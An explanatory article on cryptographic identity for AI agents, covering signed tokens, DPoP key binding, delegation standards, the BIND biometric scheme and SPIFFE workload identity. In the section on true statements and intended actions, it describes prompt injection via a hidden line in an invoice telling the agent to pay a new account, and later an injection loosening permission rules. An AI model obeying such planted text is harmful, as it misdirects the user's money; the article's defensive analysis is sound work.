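# Cryptographic identity for AI agent instances: signed tokens that name the user, agent, instance, code and model

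## What an agent credential contains and what its signature proves

An AI agent is a program, usually driven by a language model, that carries out tasks such as searching a mailbox, booking a room or paying a bill by sending requests to other software. An agent credential is a signed data object that travels with those requests and identifies their source. In its fullest form, it names the person the agent acts for, the agent's role, the running copy that sent the request, the program that copy runs, and the model that drives it. Services can use this information to decide whether to accept a request, and investigators can use it afterwards for attribution, which means tracing an action to its sources.

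Most agents carry much less than that. Many of them reach other services through OAuth 2.0, a standard framework that lets a program use a person's account without holding the person's password. The company behind the program registers it once and gets a client identifier. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft addressed to the internet's main standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes how an agent platform registers one client identifier and runs many agents under it at once, one for each user session or task. The services those agents connect to cannot tell one session from another. If a platform has 5,000 sessions open and one of them starts deleting records in a project tracker, the tracker's log shows only the platform, and the tracker's operator has to block all 5,000 sessions or none.

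Some organizations do not yet have a client identifier for each platform. *AI Identity*, a survey of the field (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), cites industry figures that 45.6% of organizations run their agents on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that several programs send with their requests, and that only 21.9% treat agents as identities of their own. These figures are second-hand and best treated as rough. An investigator can trace an action taken under a shared key only to the group that had the key.

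### Hashes and signatures

An agent credential relies mainly on a hash function and a digital signature. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single character gives an unrelated one.

A digest can stand in for a file because of two properties, second-preimage resistance and collision resistance. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, an IETF standard (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), relies on both. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody who has one file can feasibly find another with the same digest, so an outsider cannot swap in a different program under the digest of an agent's program. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two files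 that share a digest. This also stops a dishonest developer from preparing a harmless program for inspection and a harmful one with the same digest for use.

An agent's build hash is a digest of its program. It identifies the program but doesn't describe it, so an investigator who finds the hash in a log needs the program itself or a list of known builds to learn anything from it. The hash also doesn't show which program is running, because anyone can copy the build hash of a well-behaved program into a message that a different program sends. Showing what is running requires remote attestation, which is signed evidence of the software running on a distant machine.

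A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signing algorithm computes a signature from the private key and a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. If one character of the message changes, the check fails. Nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes without the private key, so a successful check shows that someone with access to that key signed exactly these bytes. To identify the company or machine that signed, the verifier must also have obtained the public key in a way that shows whose it is, for example by fetching it from the company's own website over an encrypted connection.

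A message authentication code (MAC) takes less computation than a signature and uses one shared secret both to make the tag and to check it. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015), the standard that defines the usual format for these credentials, allows either a MAC or a signature. Both protect a message against outsiders, but a MAC is much weaker evidence of who wrote the message, because a service that can check a MAC can also make one. If a payment company produces a MAC-protected token from its log as evidence, the supposed author can answer that the company might have written it. That answer fails for a signed token, because the company never had the private key.

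### An example token

A signed JSON Web Token consists of three text strings joined by periods: a header that identifies the signing algorithm, the contents, and a signature over both. The contents are a list of claims, each with a name and a value. Jones and colleagues define a claim as "a piece of information asserted about a subject". The strings are encoded so that they can be safely put in a web request, but this doesn't hide the contents, so anyone who obtains a signed token can read it unless the issuer has also encrypted it.

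Take an agent that pays invoices for a user called Alice. Its token could contain the following claims.

| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | issuer.example | the issuer, the server that signs the token |
| sub | alice | the subject, here the user |
| aud | payments.example | the receiving service, the only one that should accept the token |
| iat | 1790000000 | time of issue, in seconds since the start of 1970 (14:13:20 UTC on 21 September 2026) |
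| exp | 1790000300 | expiry, 300 seconds later |
| jti | tok-58d1 | an identifier for this one token |
| role | invoice-payer | the agent role, shared by every running copy |
| instance | inst-7f3a | the running copy that holds the token |
| build | 9c41…e07b | the build hash |
| model | example-model-2.1 | the model identifier |
| cnf | Qm3x…8LkA | the digest of a public key whose private half the instance holds |

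The names iss, sub, aud, iat, exp and jti are registered in the standard, and all six are optional. The names role, instance, build and model are private, so they have meaning only between parties that have agreed on them, though several drafts propose common names for such facts. Putting Alice under sub and her agent under role is a simplification, since delegation standards give the user and the acting agent separate claims.

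Under the standard, software must ignore any claim it does not understand, unless an application requires otherwise. A payment service that does not recognize build hashes will therefore accept Alice's token and ignore the build hash. An investigator who finds a build hash in a logged token can infer that the issuer put it there, but not that anyone checked it.

An agent credential lists role, instance, build and model separately because each identifies the agent in a different sense. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person has delegated, and warn that mixing them up leads to mismatched solutions. The same model can drive thousands of differently configured agents, and one configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous copies. A token with only the model claim would identify only a product that a great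 many people may be using.

### Issue, presentation and verification

When instance inst-7f3a starts, it generates a key pair and asks the issuer for a token. The request includes evidence of Alice's authorization and a signature that shows the instance holds the private key. The issuer checks the request, fills in the claims, adds the digest of the instance's public key under `cnf`, and signs the token.

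The issuer has stronger evidence for some claims than for others. It chose the expiry time itself, and it knows about Alice because she logged in and agreed. The instance identifier, build hash and model identifier usually come from an attester, a party that vouches for facts about the running copy. The attester is often the agent platform itself. The signature covers all the claims in the same way, so it doesn't show how well supported each one is.

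The instance then sends the payment request with the token attached. The payment service looks up the issuer's public key and checks the signature. It also confirms that it trusts this issuer for this purpose, that the audience claim names payments.example, and that the token has not expired. The audience check stops an attacker from taking a token meant for one service and presenting it to another, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) calls token redirect. The service can then apply its own rules, such as a spending limit for the role invoice-payer.

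None of this requires a call to the issuer, which makes verification fast. But if the issuer learns at second 40 that somebody has stolen the token, it cannot revoke the token at a service that checks only the signature and the clock. A service can ask the issuer about each token as it arrives, which OAuth calls introspection, but this adds a round trip. Issuers usually give tokens short lifetimes instead, so that a stolen token soon expires.

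### How long a stolen token works

Without the cnf claim, Alice's token would be a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. The token lasts 300 seconds, so a thief who copies it 20 seconds after issue can use it for the remaining 280, from any machine, for any request that the payment service permits under it. At one request a second, that is 280 payment attempts, and expiry does not reverse any that succeed. If the theft is equally likely at any moment of the token's life, the thief has 150 seconds on average.

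Jones and colleagues let services accept a token for a short time after it expires, usually no more than a few minutes, because machines' clocks differ. With a leeway of 120 seconds, the same thief has 400 seconds to use the token instead of 280.

A lifetime of 300 seconds is short by the standards of the literature. The sample response in Jones and Hardt's text gives a bearer token 3,600 seconds. In McGuinness's worked example, the platform's signed statement about an instance lasts 300 seconds, but only the issuer receives that statement, and the access token it then grants lasts 1,800. Anyone who steals the access token has up to half an hour to use it. The lifetime that matters is that of the credential the receiving service accepts, which may be longer than the five minutes a platform advertises.

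Key binding makes a copied token useless without the matching private key. In DPoP, one form of key binding, the instance sends a fresh proof with every request. The proof is a small token signed with the private key. It contains the request's HTTP method (such as POST for submitting a payment), the address it goes to, the time, a unique identifier and a digest of the access token. The service verifies the proof's signature with the public key included in the proof, then hashes that public key and compares the result with the digest under cnf in the access token. It also checks that the method, address and token digest match the request and that the proof is recent. A thief who has only Alice's token cannot produce such a proof, so a service that enforces these checks will reject the thief's requests even before the token expires.

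Thieves sometimes steal more than the token. The times below exclude clock leeway and apply to a service that accepts a proof for 60 seconds after its creation. The standard recommends a window of seconds or minutes.

| What the thief has | Longest possible use |
|---|---|
| A bearer token | 300 seconds, any permitted request |
| A key-bound token, no key | none |
| A key-bound token and one captured proof | 60 seconds, same address and method only; none if the service has already seen the proof and refuses repeats |
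| A key-bound token and a stock of proofs made in advance | 300 seconds, for the addresses that the proofs cover |
| A key-bound token and the private key | 300 seconds, any permitted request |

Software on a machine that can use the signing key can sign proofs with future timestamps, and someone can use them later from another machine. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a bank computer and then uses them elsewhere, outside the bank's audit controls. Each proof includes a digest of one access token, so the proofs stop working when that token expires. A service can shorten this period further by requiring every proof to contain an unpredictable value that the service recently issued.

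An attacker who can run code inside the agent's own program doesn't need to stockpile proofs. Even if the private key is stored in hardware and cannot leave it, the attacker can have the hardware sign new proofs for as long as the agent stays online. Fett and colleagues concede that DPoP no longer guarantees security in that situation.

Key binding helps against a stolen token only if the receiving service checks it. A service that supports only bearer tokens will most likely ignore the cnf claim and accept the token. A DPoP proof also does not cover the request body, which contains the amount and payee. Encryption protects the body in transit but leaves no signature to check later. A stored proof is therefore evidence that the key holder sent a request to the payments address at 14:15, but an investigator has to rely on the payment service's own records for the amount and payee. The standard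 permits extra signed fields in a proof but leaves it to each deployment to add them.

Key binding distinguishes instances only if each has its own key. If a platform gives all its agents the same key, the binding still protects against outsiders who steal a credential, but it doesn't show which agent acted.

### IDs for instances

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of the idea of issuing credentials to single running copies. It is a proposal with hypothetical cases and reports no trial. An ID, as the paper defines it, combines an identifier that refers to one instance of an AI system with attributes, which can be anything useful to know about it, from a safety certificate to a record of earlier incidents. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which belongs to one Boeing 747 but also lets an inspector look up information about 747s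 in general.

In one of their scam-call cases, a user starts an agent that creates several sub-agents, each of which makes calls through a telephone service that records its ID. Each sub-agent's ID links to the agent that created it. When victims complain, the police follow the links to the original agent and use the companies' logs to identify the user. The authors acknowledge that the police could probably have traced the calls through internet addresses too, so the IDs might only save time, and that the scammer could have picked a provider that issues no IDs.

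Chan and colleagues set four necessary conditions for a recipient to trust an ID. The ID must arrive as its author created it, it must really come from the author it names, it must belong to the instance that presents it, and the recipient must trust the author. Each of the first three conditions has a corresponding attack. *Tampering* changes an ID in transit, *ID spoofing* passes off a made-up ID as the author's, and *instance spoofing* uses a genuine ID for a different instance.

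Alice's token protects against these attacks to different degrees. The issuer's signature exposes tampering, because a thief who changes "invoice-payer" to "treasurer" makes the signature invalid. For the same reason, nobody else can make up a token in the issuer's name. A signed bearer token doesn't protect against instance spoofing, because a stolen token still has a valid signature. Key binding stops a thief who lacks the key, but not a platform that moves inst-7f3a's key to another copy, whether for convenience or to mislead. A DPoP proof shows possession of the key but contains no information about the process that used it.

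That leaves trust in the author, which the paper does not cover because space is limited and the social questions are complex. It also does not cover whether the attributes are accurate, which is separate from whether they are verifiable. An honest author with perfect cryptography can still link an ID to the wrong document. In the paper's example, OpenAI had released several newer versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model and its tests. An ID pointing to that card would have passed every check but described an older model.

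All of this depends on a shared definition of "instance". Chan and colleagues define an instance as a context window, the text available to the model, together with the user who started it. For most purposes, this is one chat session. They chose this definition because what the system does next depends on what happened earlier in the same session, but normally not on events in other sessions, unless the sessions interact or share something such as a bank account.

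The definition has awkward cases. If a user asks for a reply again, the new reply starts a new instance, because the conversation now has two branches that can develop separately. Under the proposal, each branch would get its own ID with a link to the common ancestor. A saved session that the user reopens would, tentatively, keep its old ID, since its history still matters. When someone combines two instances into a new system, for example by letting them debate and returning the result, the combination gets its own ID with links to both. Providers will miss some of these connections. A user's program can query two hosted sessions and merge the answers without either host noticing, and pasting an old conversation into a new window breaks the link to it.

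These cases matter when an agent makes payments. Suppose the model behind inst-7f3a proposes paying a supplier €400, but the software discards that reply after a network error and asks again. The second reply proposes €4,000, and that payment goes through. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, the payment came from a new instance. A platform that counts running processes would put both replies under inst-7f3a. A platform could honestly sign tokens under either rule, so an investigator needs to know which rule it uses before treating everything under one instance identifier as a single line of behaviour. The token identifier helps somewhat, because tok-58d1 identifies one 300-second stretch of the instance's lifetime. Chan and colleagues mention that identifiers for such stretches may become desirable.

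### True statements and intended actions

Suppose the payment service's log contains Alice's token and a matching DPoP proof from 14:15, and both verify. This proves that somebody with the issuer's private key signed the token's claims, and that somebody with the instance's private key signed a proof for a request to the payments address. It doesn't prove that the claims are true, which depends on facts outside the cryptography. For example, if the platform switched models at 14:14, the token would still show example-model-2.1 until 14:18:20. McGuinness points out that when the platform acts as its own attester, a model claim is only the platform's statement about itself, and services must not treat it as independently verified.

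Chan and colleagues worry that if people rely too heavily on insecure IDs, an attacker's agent could impersonate another user's agent. That user could then be wrongly accused and may lack the expertise to show what went wrong. They conclude that an ID should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation.

A second gap remains even when every claim in the token is true. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider exploits this by planting instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a line in white type on a white background telling whatever system processes it to send the money to a new account. If the agent obeys, it pays the wrong account even though nobody has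 stolen a token or a key. The user, role, instance, build and model in the token are all correct, and the DPoP proof is genuine because the real agent made it.

McGuinness accepts that his own design has this limit. Identity records which instance acted, but does not restrain a prompt-injected agent within the permissions it already has. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar limit that applies even without an attacker. A model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

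Chan and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which a deployer or auditor reads a running agent's history, looks for injected instructions, and attaches a certificate to the agent's ID if it finds none. The auditor would see everything the agent had handled, including Alice's invoices and perhaps her correspondence. The certificate would be another signed statement, only as reliable as the check for injected instructions.

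To find out why the money went to the new account, an investigator has to look at the invoice, the agent's instructions and the model's output. The token contains none of these, and it would have been the same if Alice had ordered the payment herself.

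## Delegation tokens: linking an agent to the person it acts for

The example token names Alice because its issuer wrote her identifier into it. An investigator would want to know how the issuer established that the agent works for her before treating the token as evidence against her. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for outside services to check this link. Their design extends OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that identifies a logged-in user to a website. The server that handles the login is called the OpenID Provider. The paper describes a framework and some use cases but reports no experiment.

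### Three tokens

Alice logs in to the provider and registers her agent there. A vendor could register it for her in the background when she creates the agent. The scheme then uses three tokens.

| Token | Signed by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| ID token | the OpenID Provider | facts about Alice, as in an ordinary login |
| Agent-ID token | the OpenID Provider | an identifier for the agent, and optionally its documentation, capabilities and limits |
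| Delegation token | Alice | references to the other two tokens (such as their hashes), the permissions she grants, and an expiry time or an address for checking revocation |

Without the delegation token, a service could see that Alice has an account and that the provider knows the agent, but nothing would connect the two. South and colleagues name the facts that a service has to confirm and leave the order open. This order would work:

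1. Check the provider's signature and the expiry time on Alice's ID token.
2. Do the same for the agent-ID token.
3. Hash both tokens and compare the results with the references in the delegation token, so that nobody can pair Alice's grant with a different agent.
4. Check Alice's signature on the delegation token.
5. Check that the grant has not expired and that Alice has not revoked it.
6. Compare the request with the permissions she granted.

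Checking Alice's signature requires her public key, but most people have no signing key that a payment company could look up, and an ordinary ID token does not include the user's public key. South and colleagues do not settle where the key would come from, and an appendix to their paper has the OpenID Provider issue the delegation token instead. If Alice signs on her own phone with a key that never leaves it, she and the payment company can rule out the provider as the source of the delegation in a dispute. If the provider signs, someone who breaks into its systems could create a delegation that Alice never gave, and it would pass every check.

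The scheme covers the user and the agent, two of the five facts in a full credential, and it can give each running copy its own identifier. The agent-ID token can also include details of the model and program, but these would only be what the owner or vendor declared at registration.

The provider also learns which services Alice's agent visits. South and colleagues count this as a privacy risk and suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user. This would also slow an investigator, who could no longer tell from two services' logs that both had dealt with the same person.

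### Impersonation and delegation

OAuth already has a standard for a simpler version of this link. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a request in which a program gives the issuer one token and receives another. The new token can follow one of two patterns, called impersonation and delegation.

Under impersonation, the new token names only Alice, so the receiving service cannot distinguish the agent from her. The same happens without a token exchange if the agent replays the token Alice received when she logged in. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes it as common current practice for agents to act indistinguishably from users. Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures that imply, by subtraction, that about a third of organizations run agents on credentials inherited from people.

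Under delegation, the agent submits Alice's token as the subject token and its own as the actor token. The issuer checks both and issues a token that names Alice in the `sub` claim and the agent in a separate `act` claim. An agent that submits no actor token can only get an impersonation token. Even when the agent submits an actor token, the issuer decides whether the new token names both parties.

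Suppose the agent pays a €400 invoice at 14:15. The payment service's log would contain one of these two lines:

```
14:15:00 POST /payments EUR 400.00 sub=alice
14:15:00 POST /payments EUR 400.00 sub=alice act.sub=inst-7f3a
```

The impersonation line would be the same whether Alice entered the payment herself, her agent made it, or a thief made it with her token. The issuer may have a record that an agent requested the token, but the standard does not require anyone to know that impersonation is happening. With the delegation line, the investigator can ask the agent platform for the history of inst-7f3a, and the payment service can block that instance without locking Alice out.

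Impersonation can also do harm before anyone investigates. In a hypothetical case from South and colleagues, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal therefore gives it the doctor's access to all the records, including a specialist's video assessment that the agent cannot process because it handles only text. The agent adds a standard caveat to its diagnosis, but the doctor overlooks it and decides on treatment without the evidence in the video. If the login had identified the user as a text-only agent, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video.

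In the delegation pattern, the issuer chooses how precisely a token identifies the agent. Jones and colleagues let the `act` claim contain any information that identifies the actor, so `act.sub=invoice-payer` and `act.sub=inst-7f3a` are both valid, but with the first, every running copy of the agent would produce the same log entry. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a separate draft from his instance profile, that existing specifications neither give a consistent way to fill in the claim nor classify the kinds of actor it can name.

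*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) is one author's proposal, despite its version number. It instead centres the token on the agent and moves the user to a claim called `delegator_sub`.

| Design | Where the user appears | Where the agent appears |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, impersonation | `sub` | nowhere |
| Token exchange, delegation | `sub` | `act` |
| OpenID Connect for Agents | `delegator_sub` | `sub` and `agent_instance_id` |

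Many services log only the subject of a token. The subject is Alice under token exchange and her agent under OpenID Connect for Agents, so each log would omit the other party. An investigator who merges logs from both kinds of service has to know which convention each one follows, or a column headed "user" will mix people with software.

Nagabhushanaradhya's tokens also cover more of the five facts. They must name the type of agent, the model, the company that provides the model and the running instance. The model's version and attestation evidence are recommended but not required. Without attestation evidence, a service that receives a token can rely only on the issuer's claim about the model.

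### Narrowing permissions at each hand-over

Agents often pass parts of a task to other agents. Each hand-over should narrow the permissions or leave them unchanged, so that no agent down the chain can do more than the user allowed. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) gives the example of a trip to Paris. A user gives a coordinating agent a signed token with a budget of $5,000. The coordinator gives a flight agent a token for $1,500 that allows it to hold seats but not to pay for them. Once the user has approved the whole plan, the coordinator revokes that token and issues another that permits payment of a more exact amount. An airline that receives the flight agent's token can follow the chain back to the user and refuse the request if any step widened the permissions or the user has since cancelled the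 coordinator's authority.

This is a proposal, and its budget check has a gap. The coordinator could give $1,500 to the flight agent and $4,000 to the hotel agent. Each amount is below the $5,000 limit, so the airline and the hotel would both accept their chains, but the total is $5,500. To prevent this, someone has to add up the amounts across both branches, and the airline and the hotel each see only their own.

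The token exchange standard suggests limiting a token's scope, OAuth's term for the list of permissions it grants, but leaves the decision to the issuer. The token can record earlier agents in the chain by nesting one `act` claim inside another, but services must ignore those earlier agents when they decide on access. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that the standard has no interoperable rules for preserving or validating this chain from one exchange to the next, and propose some in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. McGuinness's instance profile addresses who vouches for each sub-agent in a chain.

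Nagabhushanaradhya's proposal is stricter. Each step in the chain lists who delegated, to whom, when and with what scope. A service must check that the recipient in one step is the delegator in the next, that the times are in order, and that every scope is a subset of the one before. His example shows why the scope check is hard to automate. A user grants an agent `email calendar`, and that agent grants a second one `calendar:view`. A person can see that calendar access includes viewing, but a program that compares the two lists won't find `calendar:view` in the first one, and will reject the chain unless someone has defined how the permissions relate. Otsuka and colleagues identify this lack of a shared vocabulary as one of the main obstacles to enforcing narrowing in practice.

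South and colleagues suggest having the receiving agent translate the user's permissions into precise terms. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and includes a plain-English description of what the user allows. The accounting agent replies with a precise version, such as read-only access to two columns of the 2025 transactions, and the user or the first agent approves and logs it. The log then shows what the accounting agent understood its permissions to be, which would help establish where a misunderstanding arose.

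Revoking a token may not revoke the tokens obtained from it, either. Under token exchange, the new token is not tightly linked to the one the agent traded in. If Alice revokes her original token at 14:14, a token the agent obtained from it at 14:13 may still work until it expires, unless the deployment is set up to prevent this.

### What Alice's approval establishes

If every token verifies and every scope narrows correctly, the investigator knows that somebody using Alice's account approved a grant to this agent, but not that it was Alice. A colleague at her unlocked laptop or a thief with her password would have produced the same record.

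If it was Alice, she may not have understood the grant. In a white paper, South and colleagues predict that users will face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply and will start approving them by reflex. Fewer requests would mean broader grants, which give an agent more power than most of its tasks need. They recommend fixed rules for routine actions and prompts only for unusual or sensitive ones, but acknowledge that the two are hard to separate. Mistakes in sorting them either flood the user with prompts or let a critical operation through without one.

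They also propose that users describe permissions in ordinary language, which a language model converts into formal rules for the user to review. In their example, a user allows access to a project's folders except the financial ones, and the model blocks a folder called "financials2023". If the project also had a folder called "supplier-rates", the model might leave it open, and a user skimming a long list of rules could easily miss the mistake. South and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers will overlook some translation errors, and that an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write rules that allow more than the user intended.

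A valid delegation token also doesn't prove that Alice wanted this particular payment. When she clicks "pay" on a website, the click shows her intent fairly clearly. The white paper contrasts this with an agent that receives a scanned invoice and a spoken instruction, and has to work out what the user wants and how far its authority goes. Alice also granted that authority before the payment. If she allowed the agent to pay supplier invoices up to €5,000, a €4,000 payment to a fraudster's account falls within the grant, and the token is as valid for that payment as for a real one. Asking her to approve individual payments, as the Agent Authenticator system does, would bring her consent closer to the act.

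Alice may still be liable. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, which South and colleagues discuss, a principal can be responsible for acts she never authorized if a reasonable outsider would think she had. They expect verifiable delegation to reduce the need for this doctrine, because services could check the actual grant instead of relying on appearances. But if Alice signed a broader grant than she intended, a supplier or bank that relied on it would have good evidence against her. South and colleagues consider it uncertain how courts will adapt agency law to AI agents.

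### BIND: adding a face to the grant

*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) describes BIND, a framework meant to prove that the user was present at delegation by making a fresh image of their face part of the delegation token. Two images of one face never produce exactly the same bits, so the face can't serve as an ordinary cryptographic key. BIND instead uses a fuzzy commitment, which hides a message so that any measurement close enough to the original can recover it.

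When Alice assigns a task, the agent works out which permissions it needs and presents them to her with its own identifier. Her software encrypts both for the token service, then applies an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a decoder can repair a limited number of errors. Call the result *A*. A camera takes Alice's picture, and a neural network and some further processing turn it into a string of bits, *b′*, of the same length. The software combines the two strings with exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 wherever two bits differ:

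*S* = *b′* ⊕ *A*

The delegation token contains *S*, Alice's encrypted identifier and a hash of the encrypted message. When the agent begins the task, it presents this token to an identity provider that stores another string, *b*, from Alice's enrolment. The provider computes:

*S* ⊕ *b* = *A* ⊕ (*b′* ⊕ *b*)

The part in brackets has a 1 wherever the two images of Alice gave different bits. If there are few enough 1s, the decoder removes them as errors and recovers the message. The hash confirms the result. A stranger's face should leave too many errors to correct. The provider logs Alice's identifier with the hash. The token service decrypts and logs the agent's identifier and permissions, then issues ordinary session credentials.

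In the paper's headline result, the message is 1,024 bits long, the coded string is 3,072 bits, and the decoder allows up to 14% of those bits, about 430, to differ. On CFP-FF, a standard set of frontal face photographs, BIND accepted 96% of genuine matches and no false ones. With the same face model, it accepted 93.3% of genuine matches and 0.12% of false ones on a second set, and 89.2% of genuine matches and no false ones on a third. Longer messages leave more room for permissions, but at 4,096 bits the share of genuine matches accepted on CFP-FF fell to 84.8%.

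The true false match rate may also be above zero. All the CFP-FF rates are multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests about 500 comparisons of each kind, and no false matches in 500 comparisons is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Failures to recognize the right person are also a practical problem, because the provider tests the face when the agent presents the token, and by then Alice may have left and be unable to try again.

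The provider stores Alice's string *b* in readable form, and everything else needed to make a delegation token is public, including the encryption keys and the error-correcting code. The provider, or a thief with a copy of its database, could therefore make a valid token that ties Alice to an agent she has never used. A message authentication code has the same weakness. The design therefore does not support Benjamin and colleagues' claim that the result is proof the user cannot later deny. The experiments compared photographs from existing datasets, so they do not show whether a printed picture or a generated video of Alice would fool the camera. Benjamin and colleagues leave a more rigorous security analysis to future work.

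BIND gives better evidence that Alice was present when she granted the permissions. A thief with only her password could not make the token, and the token covers one agent and one set of permissions. However, it shows her presence only at the time of the grant, and the agent can act long after she has left. It does not show that she wanted a particular payment or understood the permissions. The agent itself proposed those permissions, and the software converts them into bits by a method the paper does not describe.

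It also works poorly for agents that add sub-agents as they work, because each new sub-agent has to ask the user for another face sample. Benjamin and colleagues suggest asking for a sample only for critical tasks.

### Jobs that run with nobody logged in

CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes agents that run from start to finish with no active user from agents that act for a user and carry that user's identity and intent. The standards are somewhat unclear about what the user field should contain for agents with no active user, and the answer depends on whose authority the job uses.

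Suppose in March Alice tells her agent to pay the office rent on the first of every month. In September the agent is still acting on her authority, so `sub=alice` with the agent under `act` is accurate. The agent may hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it trades for new access tokens while she is away. Jones and colleagues allow issuers to grant one for such cases. The September access token will have a September issue time, which can make a six-month-old decision look recent, so an investigator also needs the date of the grant. The `act` claim can't hold that date because the standard restricts it to identity information. Nagabhushanaradhya's delegation chain includes the time of every step.

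If the rent rises above the agreed limit, the agent can ask for a new grant without waiting for Alice to log in. Using Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, the agent contacts the issuer, which sends a request to Alice's phone and issues a token once she approves. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with agents that make many requests.

A nightly job that reconciles a company's accounts doesn't act for any one employee. Jones and colleagues note that a party acting on its own behalf is engaged in neither delegation nor impersonation, so the subject should be the job's own identifier, with no `act` claim. If the company instead entered the engineer who set the job up, the log would attribute to her transactions she didn't make, and the company might have to keep her account open after she left. It is better to record a responsible owner separately. Otsuka and colleagues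 describe guidance from an industry body, the Non-Human Identity Management Group, that every issued identity should have an owner of record. OpenID Connect for Agents requires `delegator_sub`, so the company would have to name itself or some other delegator there.

One agent may do both kinds of work, such as paying Alice's invoices and reconciling the company's accounts. It needs a different token for each, or its mistakes in the company's accounts will appear under her name. Shared agents are harder to handle. If Alice and a colleague with different permissions instruct the same agent in a group chat, `sub` can name only one of them, and South's white paper found no popular protocol that supports such an agent.

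## Identity systems in use: SPIFFE for workloads and Web Bot Auth for websites

An issuer can name Alice's agent in a token only if it can tell which program is requesting the token. Companies faced this problem long before AI agents, because their own services call each other with nobody logged in. One common solution is workload identity, which gives each workload (a piece of software running for a particular purpose) an identity that other software can check. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of open standards for doing this, and SPIRE is a program that implements them.

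An AI agent's program can be a workload under SPIFFE. Its name, called a SPIFFE ID, looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://company.example/invoice-payer`. Here `company.example` is the trust domain, which usually represents an organization or one of its computing environments. The workload proves its name with a signed credential, either a JSON Web Token or an X.509 certificate, which is the format websites use to identify themselves over encrypted connections.

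### How SPIRE checks a machine and a process

SPIRE has a central server that signs credentials and a helper program on every machine. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* calls the helper an "agent", though it has nothing to do with AI. Before the invoice payer can get a credential, an administrator has to register it. The entry might look like this for a company that uses Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines:

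```
SPIFFE ID:  spiffe://company.example/invoice-payer
Parent ID:  spiffe://company.example/finance-machine
Selector:   k8s:ns:finance
Selector:   k8s:sa:invoice-payer
```

The selectors are properties that a process must have to receive this SPIFFE ID. Here it must run in the Kubernetes namespace "finance" under the service account "invoice-payer". SPIRE then checks the machine first and the process second:

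1. The helper starts and proves which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it typically sends the server an identity document that Amazon supplies to that machine, and the server asks Amazon whether the document is valid. Elsewhere, the proof can be a key in a security chip or a single-use code from the server.
2. The server gives the helper a credential of its own and the registration entries that apply to its machine.
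3. The helper requests a certificate for each of those entries and keeps the results in a cache.
4. The invoice payer starts and asks the helper for its identity through a local connection.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, then looks up that process's properties, such as its user account or Kubernetes namespace.
6. If the properties match all the selectors in an entry, the helper hands over the certificate. It later replaces the certificate before it expires.

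The invoice payer needs no password or API key to begin this exchange, so no one can leave one in a configuration file. Its identity depends on what Amazon reports about the machine and what the operating system reports about the process. An intruder with full control of the machine could falsify the operating system's report. Hardware-rooted evidence is meant to reduce that risk.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists default lifetimes of one hour for a certificate, five minutes for a token, and 24 hours for the server's own signing key. Administrators can change the certificate and token lifetimes for each entry. The token's shorter lifetime makes sense because it is normally a bearer token, which anyone holding it can use, whereas a certificate is useless without its private key.

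### Program digests as a condition of issue

A SPIRE administrator can make the build hash one of the selectors. SPIRE's documentation for Unix systems, *Agent plugin*, lists the user and group of a process as the ordinary selectors. The program's path and SHA-256 digest are available only with the `discover_workload_path` setting, which is off by default. The helper then needs enough permission to inspect the other process, and the whole check fails if it cannot find the program file. A malicious process could also overload the helper by making it hash large files, so administrators can limit the file size or disable hashing.

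The digest also covers only part of an AI agent, because the helper hashes the executable file behind the process. If the invoice payer is a Python script, that file is the Python interpreter, which is the same for every Python program on the machine. Someone could rewrite the script to pay a different account without changing the digest. The digest is more useful for an agent compiled into a single file, but it still misses instructions and settings stored elsewhere, and any model that runs on another company's servers.

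A container digest would cover more, because a container image packages a program with the files it needs, including the Python script, and the digest changes when any of those files changes. Images also have names, but SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor*, documentation from a vendor of SPIFFE-based software, warns that a name can come to refer to a different image if someone uploads a new one under the same name. It recommends the digest for policies that need a fixed image.

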